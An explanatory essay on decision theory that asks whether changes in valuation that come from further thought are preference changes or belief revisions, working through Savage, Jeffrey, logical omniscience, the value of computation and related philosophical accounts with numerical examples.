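# Changes of Valuation Under Further Thought: Preference Change or Revised Belief

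## What it means for a valuation to change

Decision theory studies how the choices of an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) should fit with its beliefs and desires. In the standard models, an agent changes its mind only when it observes something that shifts its beliefs and changes how good its options look. People also change their minds without observing anything, when they think longer about an outcome they had already considered and end up wanting it either more or less than before. The extra thought may have improved their estimate of something they wanted all along, or it may have left them wanting something different.

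A valuation here is an agent's current judgement of how good an outcome is. The term is deliberately neutral about what that judgement is based on, because that is the point in dispute.

### Three cases

A ticket pays 100 if the millionth digit of pi is a 7, and nothing otherwise. Its owner doesn't know the digit and considers all ten possibilities equally likely, so she values the ticket at 10. Then she computes the digit, and her valuation rises to 100 if it is a 7 or falls to 0 if it isn't. She likes money exactly as much as she did before, but she has replaced her estimate of what the ticket will pay with a better one.

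A man who for years took the better paid of any two jobs stops caring about money. He has learned nothing new about what money buys, and he can still predict as well as before what a rise would do for his household, so the preference itself has changed.

A woman is offered a year abroad and likes the idea. One evening she thinks it through in detail: the flat, the language, the Sunday afternoons, the friends in another time zone. By the end she wants it less, though she has received no new information. It is open to dispute whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. She may have worked out what the year would be like from things she already knew. Picturing the Sundays may instead have changed how much she minds being alone. Or she may have thought of something she had never considered, and it is not obvious whether that counts as a better estimate or a new preference.

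### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "prefer" to mean that an agent takes one option to be more desirable or more choice-worthy than another. Most philosophers likewise treat preference as a judgement that explains choices, while many economists use the word only for the pattern of choices. On the economists' reading, the whole change in the woman with the offer abroad is that she would have accepted it yesterday and declines it today, which leaves little to ask about.

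The theory relies mainly on two conditions on preferences, completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete when they rank every pair of options as better, worse or equal. They are transitive when an agent who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it will pay to end up where she started. She trades A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A. Completeness is harder to defend. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires anyone to have a view on every comparison, and Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is discussed below, required only that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

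A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. Such a function exists if there are finitely many options and the preferences are complete and transitive. But these numbers represent only the order of the options, which isn't enough to compare gambles. For example, a coin toss between options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while a toss between options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first toss looks better. The 5 could equally be 10, since that would keep the four options in the same order, but the second average would then be 5 and the second toss would look better.

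Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got around this problem by using gambles to measure utilities. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

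The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If we choose 1 and 5 instead, the same indifference puts Bangkok at 4, and each new number is four times the old one plus one. Nothing more we could learn about her preferences would show which scale is right. If we replace every utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive, a gamble's expected utility changes from E to a·E + b, because its probabilities add up to 1. Whichever of two gambles had the higher expected utility still does. Preferences therefore fix utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility to temperature. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it means nothing to call one twice as hot as the other. The proportions between distances are the same on every scale, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way from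 Amsterdam to Cardiff on both utility scales.

An agent's utilities can all change in number without any change in what the agent values. If they all doubled, for example, the agent's preferences would stay the same. So to claim that the man values money less, we have to specify what we are comparing it with. Suppose we assign 0 to an ordinary week and 1 to a week's holiday. He was once indifferent between a certain bonus and a 3/4 chance of the holiday, and he is now indifferent between the bonus and a 1/10 chance of it. On that scale, the bonus has dropped from 0.75 to 0.1. We could instead hold the bonus fixed and say that holidays have risen in value, along with friendship, health and everything else he cares about. That would be awkward, but it would describe the same preferences in different units.

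The measurement succeeds only if the agent's preferences satisfy two more conditions. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that her ranking of two lotteries not depend on a prize that both offer with the same probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, on a scale that is unique except for its zero and unit. Independence is the contested condition. Many people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Leonard Savage, who defended a closely related condition, also violated it before reversing his choice on reflection.

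The owner's valuation of her ticket is an expected utility of this kind. Her credence (degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that the digit is a 7 is 1/10, so she values the ticket at 1/10 × 100 + 9/10 × 0 = 10. Using money in place of utility here is reasonable for small amounts but wrong for large ones.

### Savage's framework: acts, states and consequences

Lotteries come with their probabilities attached. Most decisions do not, and the agent has to supply probabilities from her own beliefs. Savage, a statistician, gave the best-known account of how she should do so in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He separated three things. States are the features of the world that the agent cannot control and is uncertain about. Consequences are the things that happen to her and that she cares about. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state, and its expected utility is

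U(f) = P(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) · u(f(s₂)) + ...

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s, P is the agent's credence and u is her utility for consequences.

In this form, the year abroad example begins before the evening of hard thinking, when she is unsure whether newcomers make friends in the town.

| | Friendly town (credence 0.6) | Unfriendly town (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Go | a sociable year abroad: 10 | a lonely year abroad: −5 |
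| Stay | an ordinary year at home: 3 | an ordinary year at home: 3 |

Going has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, against 3 for staying, so she prefers to go. If her credence in a friendly town falls to 0.5, going is worth 2.5 and she prefers to stay. If her credence stays at 0.6 but the utility she assigns to a sociable year abroad drops from 10 to 8, going is worth 2.8 and she again prefers to stay. Belief and taste are separate inputs to the calculation, and a change in either can produce the same reversal.

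Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his six axioms, exactly one probability function represents her beliefs, together with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. In this framework, if we know enough of her other preferences, we can tell whether a shift from going to staying came from a change in her beliefs, her utilities, or both.

The clean separation depends on restrictive assumptions. One of the axioms requires that the appeal of a consequence not depend on the state in which it occurs. "I drink lemonade" violates this if she likes lemonade better on hot days, so the modeller has to change the consequence to "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also needed the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including one that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The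 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a tension within the theory. The states must also not depend on the acts. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to be eighty" as a state, because smoking makes it less likely. The woman cannot use "I am lonely this year" either, although that is what she is worried about.

### Jeffrey's framework: desirability of propositions

Jeffrey removed these restrictions in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by giving up the three categories. In his theory an agent has beliefs about propositions and also finds them more or less desirable, and an act is merely a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be. To work it out, divide the ways in which A could be true by means of a partition B₁, B₂, ..., a set of propositions of which exactly one must hold. Then

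V(A) = P(B₁ given A) · V(A and B₁) + P(B₂ given A) · V(A and B₂) + ...

The weights are conditional on A so that a proposition does not count as bad merely because it is improbable. Even if the woman is nearly certain that she will stay, she can still use the formula to work out how good going would be.

Jeffrey's theory can represent loneliness explicitly. Suppose her credence that she will be lonely is 0.4 if she goes and 0.1 if she stays. Going and being lonely has a desirability of −5, and going without being lonely has 10, so V(go) = 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 10 = 4, as in Savage's table. If staying has a desirability of −6 with loneliness and 4 without it, then V(stay) = 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 4 = 3. In Savage's table, this 3 was the utility of a final consequence, but here it is an average over two ways a year at home might go. She could keep dividing each of these into more specific possibilities.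 Jeffrey's theory needs no final consequences and, unlike Savage's, does not distinguish utility from expected utility.

Belief and desire are correspondingly harder to separate. If her credence in being lonely abroad rises to 0.5, V(go) falls to 2.5, but one cannot tell from that figure alone that a belief produced it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a formula for recovering credences from desirabilities. Suppose a picnicker gives rain a desirability of −6, no rain a desirability of 4, and the empty news that it will either rain or not a desirability of 0. That 0 has to be the average of −6 and 4 weighted by her credences, so her credence in rain must be 0.4. This method requires numerical desirabilities, however, and preferences that obey Jeffrey's axioms do not always determine a single way of dividing them into belief and desire.

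### Derived and fundamental preference

A derived preference follows from an agent's other preferences together with their beliefs. For example, someone who wants a hammer only to hang a picture would stop wanting it if they no longer wanted to hang the picture or no longer believed a hammer would help. A fundamental preference rests on no other preference of the agent. The standard example is wanting a headache to stop, which needs no further purpose.

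The distinction allows a fundamental want to appear with different strengths. The textbook describes an agent who cares only about being free of pain and being admired. She assigns a utility of 1 to pain with admiration, −5 to pain without admiration, 5 to admiration without pain, and 0 to having neither. How bad pain is for her depends on her beliefs. If her credence that she is admired, given that she is in pain, is 0.5, pain has a desirability of −2. If she comes to think that suffering wins people over and the credence rises to 0.9, the desirability rises to 0.4. Her valuation of pain has gone from negative to positive, but the four utilities have not changed. Together, these utilities make up what the textbook calls her intrinsic utility function, the part of her desires that is independent of belief. Similarly, in an exercise in the same chapter, a guest wants an invitation to a party,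 stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer, with no change in what she basically cares about.

The wish for the ticket clearly derives from the wish for money. The man who stops caring about money is harder to classify, because people typically want money for the sake of other things. If he had concluded that wealth does not make people happy, he would have revised a belief, and he would value money less as a result. His fundamental preferences have changed only if he wanted money for itself, or if he no longer cares about the things he wanted it for, such as standing among his colleagues. News could prompt such a change in preference too. A colleague's early death might turn him against money without telling him anything about what money can do. The change would be a revised belief only if the news altered his view of how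 to get what he already wanted.

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) argue in *Preference Change* that fundamental change happens, though some theorists have hoped to do without it. They give the example of a smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking, and also prefers a peaceful life to one in which his friends nag him. Believing that he cannot have both, he decides that peace matters more and gives up cigarettes, though he still craves them. His beliefs and other preferences explain this decision. After some months, however, the craving turns into an aversion without any new belief or reasoning. They also describe a vegetarian who gave up meat for her health, missed bacon at first, and eventually lost the taste for it. Both examples are constructed and are not data, but it is hard to describe either change of taste as an improved estimate of anything.

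In their other main example, a diner who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. She is served a soup she finds delicious, asks what is in it, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. Cadilhac and his co-authors class this as a change in intrinsic preference, but grant that it is arguably a revision prompted by a change of belief, since she discovered a possibility she had not foreseen. Neither label fits well. Soup with turmeric appeared nowhere in her view of the options, so she had not previously assigned it a low utility or held a low credence about it. The woman with the offer abroad may likewise have left her Sunday afternoons out of her view of the options, though she had no new experience, like tasting the soup, to learn from.

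The classification matters because it may determine whether a change can be a correction. David Hume held that no argument or evidence could show a basic desire to be wrong. If he was right, only a change in a derived preference, not a fundamental one, can be a correction.

### Logical omniscience

Both frameworks idealise agents as logically omniscient, meaning that an agent already believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. This assumption comes from the rules of probability, which give credence 1 to whatever is logically necessary, and from the practice of treating logically equivalent propositions as the same proposition.

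In the ticket example, the definition of pi settles what the millionth digit is, so the proposition that it is a 7 either follows from arithmetic that the owner accepts or contradicts it. The rules therefore require her credence to be either 1, which makes the ticket worth 100 to her from the start, or 0, which makes it worth nothing. They do not permit the credence of 1/10 that a valuation of 10 requires.

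The change cannot be in her tastes either. If the digit is not a 7, then in Savage's framework there is no state in which the ticket pays. An act is an assignment of consequences to states, so holding the ticket and holding a blank slip of paper are the same act. To value the ticket at 10 and the slip at 0 is to prefer an act to itself, which no utility function can represent. In Jeffrey's framework, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The ticket pays" is then the empty set, which he leaves out of the preference ordering, and "she holds the ticket" is the same proposition as "she holds the ticket and wins nothing". She also learns nothing new by computing the digit, because the result already had credence 1, and learning something that already had credence 1 leaves all her other credences unchanged.

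The idealisation is defensible up to a point. An owner who pays 9 for a ticket that cannot win has made a bad purchase by her own standards, and a theory on which her valuation had no flaw would be missing something. But it would also be foolish of her to spend a week on the calculation for the sake of 100. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Ian Hacking, Savage himself noted that his postulates require a person to behave "in accordance with the logical implications of all that you know", even when computing a remote digit of pi would cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox.

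Hacking comments that the difficulty applies to logical consequence in general, and pi is only a convenient example. A person who knows her bank balance and every bill due this month, but has not added up the bills, is in the same position as the ticket's owner when she wonders whether she can afford a weekend away. The woman with the offer abroad is partly in that position too. She already knew that she makes friends slowly, that the contract runs through the winter and that her sister rarely answers the phone, and on one account of her evening, she put these facts together. A logically omniscient agent would have done so long before. If the standard frameworks are applied to her as they stand, they rule out that account, and her cooler view of the year has to be either a change of taste or a lapse in rationality.

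## Changes that come from calculation alone

In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), the statistician I. J. Good called a probability dynamic when thinking can change it without any new observation. The standard frameworks rule out such probabilities. One of his examples is the digit of pi, where the sensible credence in any given value is 1/10 before the calculation and 0 or 1 after it.

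His other example is chess, where a player rarely calculates to the end of the game. She can see every piece and knows the rules, so she has nothing more to observe about the position. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that before the first move, two logically omniscient players who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign.

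Real players search for good moves instead. Suppose a win is worth 1 to the player, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and at first glance she gives these results credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The position is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55 to her. Ten minutes later she has found a strong rook sacrifice, her credences are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the position is worth 0.875. Her credences have changed, but she values each result exactly as much as before.

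*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, by the computer scientists Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2014), notes that utilities, like credences, can be hard to compute, and that finding the best act can be hard even for someone who has all the probabilities and utilities. Calculation alone could explain why the utility that the woman with the offer abroad assigned to a sociable year there dropped from 10 to 8 in Savage's table, which looked like a change of taste. Suppose the 10 was a quick guess at a total. When she goes through the parts of the year, she finds that she values the work at 5, the language at 4, the new friends at 3 and the distance from her family at −4. The total is 8, and at 8 she prefers to stay. She cares about the same things as before, and to the same degree. Savage's table treats her utility as basic, but she reached it by adding up other values, so a change in the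 table's utilities does not prove a change in taste.

### Savage's difficulty and Hacking's reply

Savage raised his worry about remote digits of pi in 1967. The pressure to compute them, however much work that takes, comes from the main argument for the rules of probability. That argument uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. If the millionth digit is 3, someone who pays 10 for the ticket on 7 is guaranteed to lose money, because it is logically impossible for her ticket to win.

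Hacking replied in the same year that a guarantee the agent cannot see does not show that she is irrational. Pettigrew (2020) develops this reply in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or some other means. The bets show that she is irrational only if they lose money in every world that is personally possible for her. Before she does the calculation, the ticket's buyer has ruled out none of the ten digits. She wins in one of these ten possibilities, so by this standard paying 10 does not show that she is irrational, even though nine of the ten are logically impossible.

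The weaker standard still rules out many combinations of credences. Suppose someone offers her ten tickets, one for each digit, and she is willing to pay 12 for each. The set costs her 120 and exactly one ticket pays 100, so she loses 20 whatever the digit is. She can see this without knowing anything about pi, provided she has noticed that the digits exclude each other and that one of them must be right. Once she has noticed this, her credences in the ten digits must add up to 1. In general, each ordinary rule of probability applies again once a person discovers the logical facts behind it.

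Hacking distinguished several ways in which someone can miss an implication. They may not know that one statement implies another. They may know that it does, but not know the rule of inference that connects them. Or they may know the premises and the rule but not have put them together. Almost everyone is ignorant of the millionth digit of pi in the first way, while the woman who has not added up her bills is ignorant in the last. Hacking's standard by itself gives no basis for blaming her while excusing the ticket's buyer, even though she needs only a minute's attention, because neither of them has yet ruled out the false possibility.

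### A computed result as something learned

If we allow logically impossible worlds, we can treat a computed digit like an observed one. The ticket's owner learns which of ten possibilities is actual and revalues the ticket at 0 or 100. She updates by conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, which sets her new credence in any claim to her old credence in it given what she has just learned.

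The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a version of this in 1983 to solve a puzzle about Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein's equations turned out to entail the drift, and this seemed to support them strongly. But everyone was already certain of the drift, so learning of it could not raise anyone's credence in the equations. Garber answered that the physicists learned that the equations entail the drift, and he added this entailment to the propositions about which a person can have a credence.

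Pettigrew explains why the addition is necessary. If a physicist has credences only about the equations and the drift, discovering the entailment would rule out the possibility that the equations are true and there is no drift. She already gave that possibility a credence of 0, so her credences would not change. With the entailment as a separate proposition, her credences might be as follows.

| | Equations true | Equations false |
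|---|---|---|
| Equations entail the drift | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equations do not entail the drift | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in the equations starts at 0.3. When she proves the entailment, only the first row remains, and her credence rises to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Without observing any planet, she now values a ticket that pays 100 if the equations are true at 50 instead of 30.

Garber's method works only if the person already has an opinion about the thing she works out, and often she does not. Pettigrew therefore adds a second form of learning, in which she rules out possibilities directly by reasoning. In his example, someone has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". Only one set of weights fits these figures: 2/12 on both being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. By working through a truth table, she finds that A and B are not true together. She deletes that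 possibility and scales up the rest until they add up to 1, which leaves 1/10 for A alone, 6/10 for B alone and 3/10 for neither. Her credence in "A or B" drops to 7/10, and the value she places on a ticket on it drops from 75 to 70, even though she never had a credence in "A and B are both true". Pettigrew proves that anyone whose plan for updating does not fit this pattern is open to a Dutch book, even by the weaker standard.

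The treatment explains why the owner is rational to value her ticket at 10 before the calculation and at 0 afterwards. It explains less about what happens in between, because Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how reasoning rules out a world. This matters because a chess player who comes to think that an attack looks promising has changed her credences but may not have ruled out any possibility.

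Conditionalisation also handles errors badly. Suppose the owner makes an arithmetic mistake and concludes that the digit is a 4. Conditionalisation gives that proposition a credence of 1, and no further conditionalisation can lower it, so she could never catch the mistake by checking her work. One remedy is to let a calculation raise her credence to about 0.98, to reflect how often she makes mistakes. She then needs a rule for learning things without becoming certain of them, and Jeffrey supplied one for uncertain observations.

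### Calculation as a reduction in incoherence

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane kept the ordinary standard of coherence, by which a credence of 1/10 about a digit of pi is a fault, and asked how large the fault is. Raising the stakes can make the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book as large as one likes, so they measured the loss relative to the size of the bets. Of the several ways to do this, the simplest for the ticket is to divide the loss by the prize. If the digit is not a 7, the owner would pay 10 for a ticket that cannot win, so her incoherence is 10/100 = 0.1. If the digit is a 7, she would sell for 10 a ticket that is certain to pay 100, so her incoherence is 90/100 = 0.9. Calculating the digit correctly reduces her incoherence to 0 in both cases.

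This measure has an advantage over Hacking's approach, which permits any credence from 0 to 1 in a single mathematical statement that the person has not yet proved or refuted. If the digit is not a 7, someone who would pay 60 for the ticket is further from coherence than someone who would pay 10. The measure also shows that a calculation corrects a valuation in the sense that it removes a loss to which the agent's own credences had exposed her.

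But she cannot use the measure to decide what to do, because she would have to know the digit to find out how incoherent she is. The measure also does not distinguish thinking from luck. If the digit is a 3, a man who becomes certain of 3 because it is his lucky number removes his incoherence about the digit as completely as someone who computes it. And a large incoherence may not be worth removing, because it costs her nothing if nobody ever offers her a bet on the digit.

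### What a calculation is worth

To decide whether to calculate, an agent has to compare her choices with and without the result. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the act she will choose after it, minus the expected utility of the best act available now, minus the cost of the computation:

value of computing = (expected utility of the best act afterwards) − (expected utility of the best act now) − cost

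She takes the first expectation before computing, so it averages over the results she might get.

Suppose a shop sells the ticket on 7 for 12. Buying it without computing the digit has an expected utility of 1/10 × 100 − 12 = −2, while declining has 0, so if she doesn't compute, she should decline. If she computes the digit first, there is a 1/10 chance that it is a 7, in which case she buys the ticket and gains 88. Otherwise she declines and gets 0. The expected utility of computing first is 1/10 × 88 + 9/10 × 0 = 8.8, before the cost of computing. She should compute the digit if doing so costs less than 8.8, and otherwise decline without computing it. In Savage's case, the cost exceeds the whole prize, so she should clearly decline without computing.

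The worth of the calculation depends heavily on the price of the ticket.

| Price | Best she can do now | Expected utility if she computes first | Most she should pay to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buy: 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | buy: 8 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | buy: 2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | either: 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | decline: 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 50 | decline: 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | decline: 0 | 0 | 0 |

Computing the digit is worth most when the ticket costs 10, the price at which she is indifferent between buying and declining. When the ticket is free, computing the digit is worth nothing, because she would take the ticket whatever the digit was. The calculation could still raise her valuation of the ticket from 10 to 100. So the size of a change in valuation, even a correct one, is a poor guide to whether the calculation was worth doing.

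The formula also applies to part of a calculation. Suppose she can use a shortcut to learn whether the digit is odd or even. If it is even, she declines the ticket. If it is odd, her credence in 7 rises to 1/5 and she values the ticket at 20, for a gain of 8 at the shop's price of 12. The shortcut is worth 1/2 × 8 = 4. Once she knows the digit is odd, computing the rest is worth 9.6 to her, which is more than the 8.8 that the whole calculation was worth at the start.

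But judging a calculation one step at a time can mislead her. Suppose the method checks digits one by one, starting with 0 and then 1. If she finds that the digit is not 0, her credence in 7 rises to 1/9 and the ticket is worth about 11.1, which is still below its price. The first step cannot change her decision, so the formula gives it a value of zero. If she also finds that the digit is not 1, the ticket is worth 12.5 and she should buy it. The chance that the digit is neither 0 nor 1 is 8/10, so the two steps together are worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An agent who takes a step only if its own value justifies the effort will never take the first one. To do better, she has to evaluate whole sequences of steps, which takes further calculation and effort.

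### Good's theorem on free information

None of the entries in the last column of the table is negative. This follows from Good's 1967 proof that an agent who will use free information rationally can never expect, given her current beliefs and values, to do worse by having it.

Suppose the information will tell her which of several possibilities E₁, E₂, ... is true, and write EU(a given E₁) for the expected utility of an act a if she learns E₁. If she chooses without the information, she has to pick one act for all the possibilities. Her best choice, which we can call a\*, is worth

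P(E₁) · EU(a\* given E₁) + P(E₂) · EU(a\* given E₂) + ...

If she waits, she can choose whichever act is best for the possibility she learns. In each possibility that act is at least as good as a\*, since a\* is still available. Every term in the sum therefore stays the same or goes up. The total is strictly higher if she gives positive credence to a result after which a\* is no longer among her best acts.

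Others had the idea before Good. Pettigrew thinks Savage already knew the result when he wrote *The Foundations of Statistics*. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and mentions another in an unpublished note by Ramsey.

The proof assumes that she will learn for certain which possibility is true, update by conditionalisation, and then maximise expected utility. It also assumes that the same acts will be available to her and that learning the answer does not itself change how they turn out. A surprise party is a familiar exception to this last assumption, because learning about the party spoils it. Paul Graves (1989) relaxed the first two assumptions by extending the theorem to agents who learn from uncertain evidence and update by Jeffrey's rule. The extended theorem covers a person who allows for slips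 in her arithmetic, provided she updates by that rule.

The theorem also requires the agent's utilities to stay the same. The woman with the offer abroad values going at 4 and staying at 3. Suppose she believes that an evening's thought will teach her nothing, but has a 1/2 chance of giving her a distaste for travel, after which she would stay. By her present utilities, thinking first has an expected value of 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 3 = 3.5, which is less than the 4 she gets by accepting now. She therefore has a reason to avoid thinking, even though the delay itself does her no harm. The theorem applies only to thought that improves the agent's estimates without changing what she wants.

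Pettigrew uses the theorem to answer the objection to Hacking that, if people may be uncertain about anything they have not worked out, nobody can be criticised for refusing to think. He replies that we can criticise them whenever the benefit of thinking would have outweighed the time and effort. The woman with the bills is at fault if a minute of addition could save her from an overdraft. A logic teacher has no excuse for doubting a law she has derived a hundred times, but a first-year student may have one, because deriving it would take him much more effort. For a being that could reason instantly and without effort, by the theorem, every useful calculation would be worth doing, and Pettigrew thinks this is what was right about the ideal of logical omniscience. Looking through a telescope might still take such a being time or effort, so it need not know all the empirical facts.

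The theorem requires a credence for each personally possible world, but people usually have credences in only a few propositions, which fit many different ways of distributing credence over worlds. A calculation may look worthwhile on some of these distributions and not on others. Pettigrew proposes that rationality requires the calculation only if it is worth the effort on all of them. This rule is cautious, and it may require very little of a person with few settled opinions.

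### Choosing a program to run

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), an agent chooses a program to run, in the form of a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer), and the program determines her act. Her utility depends on the act's outcome and on the program's complexity, which may stand for its running time, the memory it uses, or how hard it was to think of. She picks the program with the highest expected utility.

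Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who is asked whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime and may pass. A correct answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1. Running a program for more than 2²⁰ steps incurs a penalty of 10, so a correct answer that comes too late is worth nothing. Suppose she is sure that a program always gives the right answer and is 2/3 confident that it will finish in time. Running it has an expected value of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or about 6.7, so she should run it. If she thought it had less than a 1/10 chance of finishing in time, she should pass, and it would be rational for her to remain ignorant of whether the number is prime.

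The model can assign value to information that the usual theory treats as worthless. In another of their examples, a safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth a million dollars to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Someone offers her the first 20. Learning them would leave her credence in each possible secret number at 0.001. But it would cut the combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million, which may make it worthwhile to run a program that opens the safe.

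People with the same evidence can also end up with different opinions without anyone being irrational. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1 after reading some signals, each of which is more likely than not to be right. A correct guess earns 1, and reading each signal slightly reduces her payoff. If signals are right 70 percent of the time and each reduces her payoff by 0.1, reading the first is worthwhile because it raises her chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.7. Reading two more would raise it only to 0.784 and reduce her payoff by another 0.2, so she should read one signal and ignore the rest, however many there are. A second person with the same signals but a different initial leaning may need to read more before he stops, and may reach the opposite conclusion. Similarly, two people thinking over the same job offer could value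 it differently because they stopped at different points, not because they want different things.

The framework is less useful for describing a person's valuation partway through a calculation. It assigns each program an expected utility before it runs and a result when it stops, but no changing estimate in between, whereas a dynamic probability changes throughout the calculation. The framework also relies on the same impossible worlds as Hacking's reply. To represent an agent's uncertainty about whether a number is prime, Halpern and colleagues include states in which a non-prime number is prime, and others in which a program stops at a point where it would actually continue.

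In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presents an argument that seems to show that calculation is never rational if it takes any time or effort. In the year-abroad case, the woman can go, stay, or spend an hour working out which has the higher expected utility and then do that. Suppose spending the hour lowers her utility by 0.5, and her credence that she will find going to be better is 0.7. The third option is then worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.2. A weighted average of 4 and 3 can't exceed 4, even before subtracting the 0.5, so whatever her credence, she would do better simply to go.

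This argument does not apply to the ticket in the shop. Schwarz assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the facts that decide how well each option turns out, and he regards exceptions as highly unusual. That is plausible when a person is only multiplying her own credences by her own utilities, since she learns nothing from the product about whether the town is friendly. But if she computes the digit, she buys the ticket exactly when it wins. Such exceptions are common. A chess player's search, an engineer's stress calculation and the sum of the month's bills all bear on whether an option turns out well.

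Where the argument does apply, Schwarz considers two replies. The first is that calculating is a way of choosing between acts like going and staying, so we should compare it only with other ways of choosing, such as trusting one's instincts. This would make calculation rational in some cases and not others, as in Halpern and Pass's model. Schwarz doubts that a person must always choose a method before she chooses an act. If she must, she would presumably need a method for choosing the method, and so on without end.

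Schwarz finds the second reply stronger. The argument gave the woman a credence of 0.7 that the calculation would favour going, although her own credences and utilities already entail that it would. An agent who obeys the rules of probability would be certain of the result and would gain nothing from an hour of calculation. Anyone who would gain from it has broken those rules, and Schwarz concludes that it is then unclear whether she ought to maximise expected utility. He raises a related doubt about Halpern's models, which require credences over impossible worlds. Hacking and Pettigrew offer an account of when such credences are rational, but the regress is harder to remove, because Halpern and colleagues can lower an agent's utility to reflect the difficulty of finding a program but still assume that she can compare the expected utilities of all the programs without effort.

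## What a valuation could be mistaken about

The ticket's owner could be wrong about a definite fact, because the digit of pi doesn't depend on how she values the ticket. The same is true of a position in chess and the sum of a month's bills. It is less clear what the woman with the offer abroad could have been wrong about when she valued going at 4. Her later, lower valuation is a revised belief only if the earlier one was wrong about some fact, or estimated it less accurately. That fact might be what the year would lead to, how good it would objectively be, what she would want after full reflection, or how well it would serve the desires she already has.

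### The outcome's further consequences

It is easiest to accept that a valuation could be mistaken about consequences. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the glass he is holding contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to drink it only because he has a false belief about what it is. If he learned the truth, he would put the glass down but still want a gin and tonic as much as before.

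Thought alone can correct a belief of this kind. The woman already knows about the contract and how slowly she makes friends, and she can infer from this that she will spend most Sundays alone until spring. If she had vaguely assumed that she would have friends by October, her first valuation rested on a poor forecast. She could test the forecast by going and keeping a diary. What she recorded would not depend on how she values the year now, so it makes sense to call the forecast mistaken.

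The diary could also record how she felt, so forecasts of her own feelings belong here too. But two people can forecast the same Sundays and feelings and still disagree about how much the feelings matter. The woman has not corrected a forecast if she predicted twenty lonely Sundays both before and after her evening of thought and only came to care more about loneliness and less about her career.

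The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to apply this candidate to every case. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), they proposed that basic tastes are the same in everyone and never change, and that apparent changes of taste come from changes in how hard it is for people to get what they always wanted. On their account, a heroin addict has always wanted euphoria. Each dose makes euphoria harder to produce later, so he takes more of the drug. People who throw out the jackets they loved ten years ago have always wanted social distinction, which the old jackets no longer provide.

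Models of this kind fit a great deal of behaviour, but that isn't good evidence that tastes are stable. If we may assume any underlying want, we can usually find a stable one that matches a change in someone's choices, whether or not the person ever had it. The evening of thought is also hard for these models to explain, because the woman consumed nothing that evening and no price changed. Stigler and Becker would have to say that she revised some forecast. Perhaps she did, but the only reason their theory gives to think so is its assumption that tastes never change.

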